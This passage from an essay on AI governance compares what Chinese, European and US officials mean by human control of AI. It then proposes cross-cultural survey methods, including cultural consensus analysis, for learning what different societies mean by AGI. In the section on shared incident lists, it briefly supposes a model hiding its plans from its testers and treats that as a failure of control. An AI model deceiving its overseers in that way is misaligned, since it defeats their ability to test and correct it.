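The Chinese and European texts might seem to reflect a cultural difference, with Asians preferring order under the state and Europeans preferring individual liberty. Politicians and scholars argued about this idea long before AI became important. In the early 1990s, leaders including Lee Kuan Yew of Singapore and Mahathir Mohamad of Malaysia claimed that Asian societies put family, community and order before personal freedom. Singapore's government adopted a set of national values in 1991, including "nation before community and society above self". Supporters pointed to East Asia's rapid growth and objected to Western governments treating their own institutions as the standard for everyone.

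In his 1997 lecture *Human Rights and Asian Values*, the economist Amartya Sen saw no set of values that all people in Asia, more than half of humanity, share and others lack. Individual traditions also contain conflicting views. Confucius, whom defenders of obedience cite, advised telling a ruler the truth even if it offends him. In India, the emperor Akbar defended freedom of religion in the 1590s, when the Inquisition was still burning heretics in Europe, but the *Arthashastra*, an ancient Indian manual of statecraft, is thoroughly authoritarian. Plato and Augustine did not favor liberty either, so the label "Western values" is just as selective.

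Sen also noted that mostly people in power presented obedience as the Asian tradition, and that the dissidents they silenced were Asian too. One of those dissidents was Kim Dae-jung, who became president of South Korea in 1998. In 1994 he answered Lee by citing the Confucian philosopher Mencius, who held that people may overthrow a bad ruler.

Sen's examples don't show what most people in Asia want today. People could know all about Akbar and still prefer order. But the only good way to check a government's claim that its citizens prefer order is to let them speak and organise freely, and those are the liberties in dispute.

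Someone applying the Asian values argument to AI would defend China's 2023 rules on generative AI, which require content to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid material that incites people to subvert the state. They would argue that a chatbot talking to hundreds of millions of people can threaten social harmony, and that a community may protect itself. The concern isn't absurd, and European governments also restrict some speech online.

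But Chinese law also gives individuals some control. Since 2022, apps have had to let users turn off personalised recommendations. Under the Personal Information Protection Law of 2021, people can refuse a decision that has a major effect on them if a machine made it alone. In practice, these rights are mostly useful against companies, whereas the content rules protect the state. This fits Sen's suspicion better than an explanation based on collectivist culture, because individuals get control where it limits the rulers least. Europe's exemption for national security is a milder example of the same pattern.

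In Shanghai, Xi said that AI should not erode "the diversity of world civilizations". Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, applies this to Taiwan, where developers are building a language model with traditional Chinese characters and the languages of ethnic minorities, partly to depend less on Chinese data. She finds it hard to imagine Beijing supporting the project. Xi was defending differences between countries, but Sen was concerned with differences within them. The survey of control and connection also found more variation within countries than between them.

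"Collectivism" also merges control by a community with control by the state, and the two often conflict. A Māori broadcaster exercises community control when it withholds its recordings from technology companies, as does a tribal council when it votes against data centres on its land. Singapore's slogan ranks the nation above such communities. A government could cite communal values to justify taking a village's health records for a national AI system, and the village could cite the same values to refuse. None of the six texts clearly gives a local community the power to refuse.

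### Same words, different reasons

Officials who say that humans must control AI might all mean the same thing. They might have chosen a phrase vague enough for everyone to sign. Or they might mean different things but fear some of the same accidents.

At their May 2026 summit, Trump and Xi agreed on "strategic stability", a phrase their governments define differently, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*. "Human control" is also open to interpretation. In both countries it seems to mean, in part, control by one's own side. Chinese officials include freedom from foreign technology, while Bessent calls the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. In the week of the Shenzhen talks, his government took steps to tighten China's access to advanced chips. Several people at Chinese laboratories told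 Graylin that such restrictions make AI less safe, because a laboratory short of computing power will test less thoroughly.

Some evidence points to a shared meaning. Paul Triolo, one of Graylin's co-writers, reports that a leading AI safety researcher joked that Xi's remarks on safety "could have been written by me". In the DigiChina forum, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group sees a real change in tone. She argues that as Chinese models approach the frontier, China's leaders have more reason to show foreign audiences that they have the same concerns. She leaves open whether action will follow. But Chris McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, expects Beijing not to negotiate in good faith on AI safety.

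A signature can't settle this, because signing costs so little. Suppose a government that sincerely wants human control would sign a sentence promising it 95% of the time, and an insincere one 90% of the time. Suppose too that a sincere government would delay its country's best model after a failed safety test 30% of the time, and an insincere one only 3%. An observer who starts with even odds should conclude:

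chance of sincerity after a signature: 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 51%

chance of sincerity after a delay: 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.03) ≈ 91%

These numbers are invented, but the difference between cheap and costly conduct doesn't depend on the exact values.

Two governments could both be sincere about control, and make real sacrifices for it, while meaning different things by it. A shared list of AI incidents, which Graylin recommends, would reveal such differences. If a chatbot spent a day answering questions about banned political subjects, Chinese regulators might report a failure of control, but British regulators probably wouldn't. If a model hid its plans from the people testing it, British officials would want the incident near the top of the list. If Chinese officials wanted it there too, before the model had done any visible harm, that would be good evidence that 失控 and "loss of control" mean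 much the same. Agreement about a drone that attacked without its commander's approval would be weaker evidence, since every government has reason to object to that.

If governments were instead acting on common interests, they would cooperate where the other side's accident could hurt them, for example by exchanging warnings about criminals who use AI to design a pathogen, but would not accept limits on their own systems. Graylin thinks agreements on misuse in cyber, biological and chemical attacks are the most likely to succeed. He points to the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the American and Soviet navies, while still adversaries, adopted rules on signals and distances to avoid collisions without having to agree on what the sea should be used for.

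So far the public record contains far more statements about human control than actions showing whether governments use the idea to compete or will keep to it at their own expense. The record is consistent with vague wording and some common interests, and the shared meaning is clearest in the narrow sentence about nuclear weapons. The planned channel for AI incidents could provide better evidence. A government that used it only to complain about the other side's models would be using human control to compete, while one that reported a failure in its own best model before anyone else found out would be giving up an advantage to keep its promise.

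## How to ask different societies what they mean by AGI, and what to do with the answers

A shared list of AI incidents could show what governments mean by control, but researchers have to ask everyone else what they mean by AGI. Almost any question they ask will suggest part of the answer. For example, someone who asks "Should we build machines as intelligent as people?" already assumes that machines and people can be intelligent in the same way. Three large projects have asked people around the world about AI. None set out to learn what AGI means, but comparing them is useful because they differ in how much they told people before asking and in whom they failed to reach.

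### Three attempts to ask the world

Visitors to the Moral Machine website choose who should die when a driverless car's brakes fail. Each scenario has two outcomes, such as killing three elderly pedestrians or killing a man, a woman and a boy in the car. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine experiment*, collected 39.61 million of these decisions from 233 countries and territories and used them to estimate nine preferences. On average, people wanted to save humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old.

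The 130 countries with at least 100 respondents fell into three clusters, which Awad and colleagues call Western, Eastern and Southern. The preference for saving the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster, which includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. Translation probably doesn't explain the clusters, because they also appeared among visitors who looked only at the pictures and never opened the written descriptions.

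The researchers wrote both the scenarios and the possible answers, and visitors could only choose between them. In 2017 a German ethics commission said that a driverless car must not distinguish between people by age or other personal features. Visitors who agreed could not say so in the scenarios. An optional survey afterwards let people state how much age and the other factors mattered to them, but the researchers left those answers out of their published analysis. The closest visitors could come in the scenarios was to keep the car going straight every time, and because the site placed young and old people at random, those choices would cancel out in the average for age. A country where half the visitors refuse to rank lives by age and half strongly favour the young can therefore have the same average as one where everybody mildly favours the young.

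Global Dialogues gives respondents more say. The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, runs it as a series of online sessions with about 1,000 people each. *Built on Shared Knowledge* reports that the eighth round had 1,041 people in 64 countries. Participants write answers in their own words in one of seven languages, software translates the answers, and other participants vote on them. *How the Collective Intelligence Project is democratizing AI development* (Banks, 2025) describes this process on the website of Prolific, the company that recruits the participants. But the organisers choose the topics, and the project's *Global Dialogues* invites AI companies, governments and others to submit questions.

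The project's best-known result shows how easily a finding can change meaning, even when every summary is in English. Banks says that 58% of people trust their AI chatbot and 30% trust their elected representatives. Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI* reports that 58% trust chatbots *more than* representatives, and that 37% think AI could make better decisions for them than their government representatives. Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* gives 58% as the share who think AI could make better decisions than local representatives. If everyone who trusts a politician also trusts a chatbot equally, Banks's figures would mean that only 28% trust chatbots more, not 58%. Some of the numbers may come from different rounds, but a reader can't tell which.

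For the third project, van Liemt, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Perspectives and Expectations for Generative AI*, surveyed 5,629 people in 13 countries between September 2024 and January 2025. The researchers, all at Google, asked people what the word "culture" meant to them before showing them any list. Europeans tended to mention music, literature and history, while people in Asian countries more often mentioned ancestors and the nation. Respondents then chose, from a list of 19 identities, the three that mattered most to their culture. "Religion or tradition" ranked in the top three in every country.

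In one result that looks partly like an effect of translation, 60% of Italians but only 12% of Germans included education among their choices. The Italian *cultura* can also mean being well read, for which German has a separate word, *Bildung*. That can't be the whole explanation, because the Portuguese word has the same double meaning and only 21% of Brazilians chose education. AGI is a harder case because, unlike the word the researchers asked about, it isn't a term that everyone knows.

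| | Moral Machine | Global Dialogues | Culture and generative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | Millions of website visitors | About 1,000 a round | 5,629 |
| Where | 233 countries and territories | Around 60 countries a round | 13 countries |
| Main question | Whom should the car spare? | Varies, including trust, companionship and jobs | What is culture, and what should AI never depict? |
| Languages | 10 | 7 | 10 |
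| Supplied in advance | Both outcomes and every character | Topics and questions | Lists of identities and types of heritage, after an open question |
| Least likely to take part | People offline or not curious about driverless cars | Rural people | People offline, and those who don't read the survey language well |

The culture survey has gaps within countries too. Only 56 people took part in Cameroon, all in French. Indians and Nigerians answered in English, which leaves out most people who are comfortable only in Hindi, Hausa or another local language. The published age table lists every Nigerian respondent as under 35, which is either a serious gap or an error in the table.

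### What a thousand people are worth

Evan Hadfield, who works at the Collective Intelligence Project, measured how closely its samples match the world's population. The score in Hadfield (2026), in *The Global Representativeness Index*, compares each group's share of the sample, p, with its share of the population, q:

score = 1 − ½ × Σ|p − q|

Suppose 60% of a country's people live in the countryside but only 20% of the sample does. The score is 1 − ½ × (0.4 + 0.4) = 0.6. Researchers can correct the imbalance by counting each rural answer three times and each urban answer as half an answer, but then the result depends heavily on the few rural respondents. With these weights, 1,000 respondents give the precision of a random sample of 500.

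When Hadfield divided people by country, gender and age, Global Dialogues scored between 0.33 and 0.36 for representativeness. Even a perfectly chosen sample of 1,000 could reach only about 0.79, because there are more groups than people in the sample. After weighting, an average round was about as precise as a random sample of 189 people, with a margin of error of roughly 7 percentage points instead of 3. Dividing people by country and by city or countryside reduced the equivalent random sample to about 96 people, because so few rural people took part.

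Other surveys interview more people in fewer countries. The World Values Survey, which interviews tens of thousands of people, scored only 0.20 but was equivalent to a sample of about 5,700. Afrobarometer interviewed 53,444 people in 39 African countries. Judged against those countries alone, it scored 0.53 and was equivalent to a sample of about 16,000.

A study of what AGI means should follow Afrobarometer's example and cover a few places well. A thousand people spread over 60 countries is about 17 per country, too few to draw conclusions about any one of them. Phone calls and visits also reach people whom online panels miss. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) interviewed about 1,000 people in each of 21 countries, mostly by telephone (UNDP, *2025 AI Survey Methodology*), and in 36 languages (UNDP, *2025 Global Survey on AI and Human Development*).

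### A study of what AGI means

The study could begin with interviews in four countries, perhaps Zambia, Japan, Mexico and the United States. Without mentioning AGI at first, interviewers would ask people to list what a very intelligent person does, and then what a very intelligent machine would do. Half the respondents would get the machine question first, because the first list may influence the second. The study needs both lists because someone may expect a clever neighbour to be kind but not expect kindness from a machine.

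Researchers would then turn the common answers into yes-or-no questions, such as "Must a machine notice what needs doing without being told?" The questions would come from every country's lists, and people in every country would answer all of them. This would avoid the problem with the research on *nzelu* and American ideas of intelligence, in which each group answered different questions.

Local researchers should write the items in their own languages from the lists they collected, so that items are also translated into English instead of all starting there. For each language, two translators would work separately and compare results, and someone who hasn't seen the original would translate the items back. The Moral Machine's translators also used back-translation, which catches many errors but can miss differences in how readers understand a word. For example, the Chinese 通用 comes back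 as "general" whether readers take it to mean useful for many tasks or similar to a human mind. To catch these differences, interviewers would ask a few people to explain each item in their own words.

Using English to save money would lose participants as well as meaning. Behavioral Scientist's *Helping Scientists Take Their Research Global* describes people in Turkey who declined studies in English because they found the lack of a translation disrespectful. In Kazakhstan, people dropped out when they were given a consent form in dense legal English. The people who stayed probably differed from those who left.

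After the items, interviewers would describe invented machines and ask whether each is AGI. Some respondents would hear the local term, others the English abbreviation, and others a plain description. One machine might pass every exam but be unable to pick up a cup, while another does all the work of an office but deceives its users. Interviewers would also ask why respondents answered as they did, because the term means the same thing in different societies only if people's reasons match as well as their answers.

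Every question needs "I have no view" as an answer. When van Liemt and colleagues asked whether AI should never depict some part of the respondent's culture, between 21% and 36% of respondents in each country were not sure. In Japan, 35% said yes, 30% said no and 35% were not sure, so forcing a choice could have produced a majority for either side. The problem will be worse for AGI. A quarter of the Cameroonian respondents had never heard of even generative AI, compared with 3% in Japan. Gallup faced the same difficulty when it wrote AI questions for more than 140 countries. Lau and Nugroho explain in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* that a question that makes sense in one country may confuse people in another. "I have never heard of this" and "I would rather not say" should also be separate answers, since the first may reflect the news people get and the second may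 reflect fear.

The sample should be split by schooling and region as well as by country. Suppose that in both countries A and B, 70% of people who finished secondary school say AGI must be fast, and 30% of everyone else does. If 80% of people in A finished school but only 20% in B did, the national figures are:

country A: 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 30% = 62%

country B: 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 30% = 38%

People with the same schooling gave the same answers in both cultures, but a newspaper would report a 24-point gap between the two. The study has 16 groups because it covers two levels of schooling, city and countryside, and four countries. Interviewing 100 people in each group makes 1,600 interviews, enough to find large differences between groups but not small ones.

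### Marking a test without the answers

The researchers would then have thousands of yes-no answers and no answer key. Anthropologists have the same problem when they ask villagers about plants or illnesses, because they don't know which answers are right by local standards or who knows most. In *Culture as Consensus*, Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986) showed how to estimate both from how often people agree with each other. They define a person's competence as the chance that the person knows an answer rather than guesses it.

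An earlier study of the Aguaruna, an Amazonian people, supports the idea that agreement reflects knowledge. The anthropologist James Boster walked people through gardens and asked them to name each manioc plant. Those who agreed most with others also gave the most consistent answers when he asked again later, as people who knew the plants would.

The method, cultural consensus analysis, makes three assumptions. Everyone is working from the same answer key, people answer independently of each other, and all the questions are equally hard. On a yes-no item, two people who both know the answer will match. If at least one is guessing, they will match half the time. If their competences are D₁ and D₂, the share of items on which they match, M, is therefore:

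M = D₁D₂ + ½ × (1 − D₁D₂)

which rearranges to:

2M − 1 = D₁D₂

So 2M − 1, the agreement corrected for guessing, equals the product of their competences. Suppose three people answer 200 items about AGI:

| Pair | Matching answers | M | Corrected agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | 172 | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| Ana and Chipo | 163 | 0.815 | 0.63 |
| Ben and Chipo | 156 | 0.78 | 0.56 |

Multiplying Ana's two figures and dividing by the third cancels out Ben and Chipo and leaves the square of Ana's competence:

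0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56 = 0.81, so Ana's competence is 0.9

Ben's is then 0.72 / 0.9 = 0.8, and Chipo's is 0.63 / 0.9 = 0.7.

These competences also help to find the answer key. Counting lucky guesses, Ana is right 95% of the time, Ben 90% and Chipo 85%. If Ana says that AGI must have a body and the other two say it need not, the chance that "no" is the shared answer is:

(0.05 × 0.90 × 0.85) / (0.05 × 0.90 × 0.85 + 0.95 × 0.10 × 0.15) ≈ 73%

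Two less competent people outvote the most competent one here, but not by much.

The word "competence" can mislead here, because the score measures how closely a person's answers match the group's shared answers, not how well the person understands the subject. A leading AI researcher who rejects the popular idea of AGI would score low.

Three people are too few to test the model's assumptions, because some set of competences will usually fit the three figures for agreement between pairs. A fourth person adds three more pairs but only one more competence, so the model can then fail to fit. Romney and colleagues report good results from as few as four people when the subject is familiar to them, which AGI is not.

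### Pooling two societies

To test whether two societies share a meaning, researchers put everyone's answers together and check whether one answer key still explains the pattern of agreement. If it does, a Zambian and an American should match about as often as two equally competent Zambians. If the two societies have different keys that give the same answer on a share s of the items, then for a pair from different societies:

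corrected agreement = D₁D₂ × (2s − 1)

Suppose everyone's competence is 0.8. Two people from the same society then have a corrected agreement of 0.64. Two people from different societies also have a corrected agreement of 0.64 if their societies' answer keys are identical, but it falls to 0.32 if the keys differ on a quarter of the items and to zero if they differ on half.

Researchers usually test this with a factor analysis of the people instead of the questions. One strong factor suggests one shared key, and a common rule of thumb requires the first factor to be at least three times as large as the second. With two equal groups of equally competent people, the ratio works out as:

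first factor / second factor = s / (1 − s)

Two societies that disagree on a fifth of the items therefore have a ratio of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4 and pass. If 40 of the 50 items concern problem solving and 10 concern responsibility, the societies could disagree on every responsibility item and still appear to share one meaning of AGI.

Unequal samples make this worse because the larger group dominates the result. If 90 of 100 people come from one society, the ratio is 9 even when the two societies' keys agree on only half the items, as two unrelated keys would by chance. Researchers should recruit equal numbers from each society, compare agreement within and between the societies directly, and publish the result for each item.

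Answers may also match without showing that two societies share a meaning. If respondents in both countries say yes to almost anything, their answers will often match, so half the items should be worded so that "no" expresses the view that "yes" expresses in the other half. Graduates surveyed online might agree because they all watched the same American videos. They would then share a meaning, but only with people like them.

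Failing the test is just as hard to interpret. Romney and colleagues write that people may not share knowledge of the subject, the culture may not have settled answers about it, or something else may have gone wrong. A society where few people have heard of AGI would fail before anyone compared it with another. *Analyzing Cultural Consensus with Proportional Reduction in Error (PRE)* (Lacy and Snodgrass, 2016) offers an alternative to comparing factor sizes, based on how much a model improves predictions of people's answers. But no statistic can make up for missing items. The comparison also needs measurement invariance, since a badly translated item will look like a disagreement.

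### One definition, several, or none

The next step depends on where the disagreements are. If people everywhere list much the same abilities but illustrate them differently, one core definition with local tests would work. *A Unified Framework to Quantify Cultural Intelligence of AI* (Dev, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach to a related idea, a machine's skill in dealing with different cultures. It defines the skill once, in general terms, and lets the measurements vary. It mentions the haiku, which has the same structure everywhere, though Japanese poets count short sound units and English ones count syllables. A core definition of AGI might require a machine to learn nearly any mental task that adults around it can do, while examiners in each country choose the tasks.

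But somebody has to write the core. Dev and colleagues, all at Google, took their list of cultural topics from AI benchmarks and academic literature, expanded it with a language model, and had some of their own team review it. They call the list illustrative, and that's a reasonable way to start. For AGI, it would be better to start from the lists that people in four countries gave, because a hidden disagreement does the most damage in the core.

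If societies disagree about the core, for example over whether AGI must be responsible, it would be more honest to keep several definitions and name them. A laboratory could then report that its system meets the ability definition but not the responsibility one. Companies would advertise whichever definition they had met, as they can now, but readers would know which one it was. Countries negotiating a treaty would still have to choose which definition to use.

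A treaty might do better to name specific capabilities instead of AGI. For example, two governments could promise to tell each other before running a system that can carry out AI research for a month without human direction. An official who thinks AGI needs a body and one who thinks it arrived years ago could both apply that rule. They might still disagree about what counts as "human direction", and choosing which capabilities to name is also a value judgment. A list can also miss a dangerous ability that nobody foresaw.

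### Should researchers give up AGI as a goal?

*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* extends the idea of naming capabilities to research itself. It argues that sharing the word "AGI" gives researchers a false impression that they want the same thing. For example, OpenAI's charter defines AGI by the work it can do, but the company and Microsoft reportedly agreed in a contract that AGI meant AI able to earn at least $100 billion in profits.

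The paper describes five other ways AGI makes research goals worse. Vague goals lead to experiments that nobody can refute. Researchers treat political and ethical choices as technical ones. Money, luck or the available hardware leads them to adopt goals that lack merit. One explanation for China's interest in robots is similar to this. Calling a system general lets its makers put off deciding what it is for. The communities and academic fields that AGI will affect have little part in choosing the goal, even though its supporters expect AGI to serve everyone.

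The paper therefore recommends pursuing many, more specific goals at once and giving other disciplines and communities a larger role in setting them. Its complaint about exclusion doesn't depend on how a culture views intelligence, since people in Kaitāia could agree completely with OpenAI's definition and still object to not being asked.

Defenders of AGI can reply that a bad definition should be replaced with a better one. The paper cites the levels proposed by Morris and colleagues, which separate some of the disagreements that other definitions combine, and concedes that such efforts might succeed. But it argues that people usually want AGI to be a single goal for the whole field, which conflicts with having many goals, and that people now attach hopes and fears to the word that no definition can remove. The second point seems right. When Brockman welcomed reporters to the "AGI era",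 few readers would have asked which definition he meant.

The paper is weaker on what should replace AGI. It proposes supporting and benefiting human beings as the overall goal, if researchers need one. That goal is at least as vague as AGI, and Menkiti, OpenAI and the Chinese government could all accept it. The paper looks to democratic processes to settle what counts as a benefit, but no such process exists for the whole world.

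Another reply is that AGI may be worth naming because the combination of abilities matters. A system that can write software, persuade people and manage money could do things that three separate systems could not, and a government that monitors each ability separately might notice the danger too late. Someone who wants to drop the term can add that combination to the list of capabilities, but would then be describing something close to AGI. Even if researchers dropped AGI as a goal, that would not stop OpenAI or DeepSeek from pursuing it.

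These arguments are a good reason to keep the term out of laws and treaties, where people who disagree about AGI will have to apply the same text. The term can still be used in public debate and in research on what people mean by it.

### Who answers for a society?

A random sample is a good way to learn how people use a word, because each speaker's usage counts, but it doesn't give anyone the authority to accept a technology on other people's behalf. If 70% of Zambians in the study said that AGI need not be responsible, a company couldn't treat that as Zambia's consent to an irresponsible machine. The participants in the Indigenous workshops in Hawaiʻi declined to speak for their communities.

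Counting everyone equally can also leave small peoples out of the sample. There are about a million Māori, so a sample of 1,000 that matched the world's population would probably include none. Hadfield suggests making each group's share of the sample proportional to the square root of its population, so that a group 100 times larger than another would have only 10 times as many respondents. That helps middle-sized groups, but the Māori would still need a study of their own, preferably one that they run and can decide not to publish.

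The way researchers combine answers can hide dissent within a society. The software behind Global Dialogues ranks written answers by how much agreement they attract, so few people may read an unpopular answer. Cultural consensus analysis can also hide dissent by giving dissenters low competence scores, as if they were guessing. Researchers can test whether they were by checking how often the dissenters agree with one another. Suppose 20 of 100 people score low, but any two of them match on 82% of the items. Their corrected agreement is 2 × 0.82 − 1 = 0.64, which implies a competence of 0.8 on their own answer key. These 20 people share a second meaning of AGI, which researchers should report beside the majority's.

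Some dissenters will speak only if they are safe, so interviewers may need to let people answer in private. In a country with strict censorship, even that may not be enough. Publishing the answers also carries risks. Van Liemt and colleagues warn that national averages can create new stereotypes, and that a detailed map of what offends people in each country would help anyone spreading disinformation.

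Before publishing, the researchers could take their summary back to the people they interviewed. If the summary says that people in Katete think AGI must be responsible, and a third of those present say they don't think this, the published result should include their objection in their own words.
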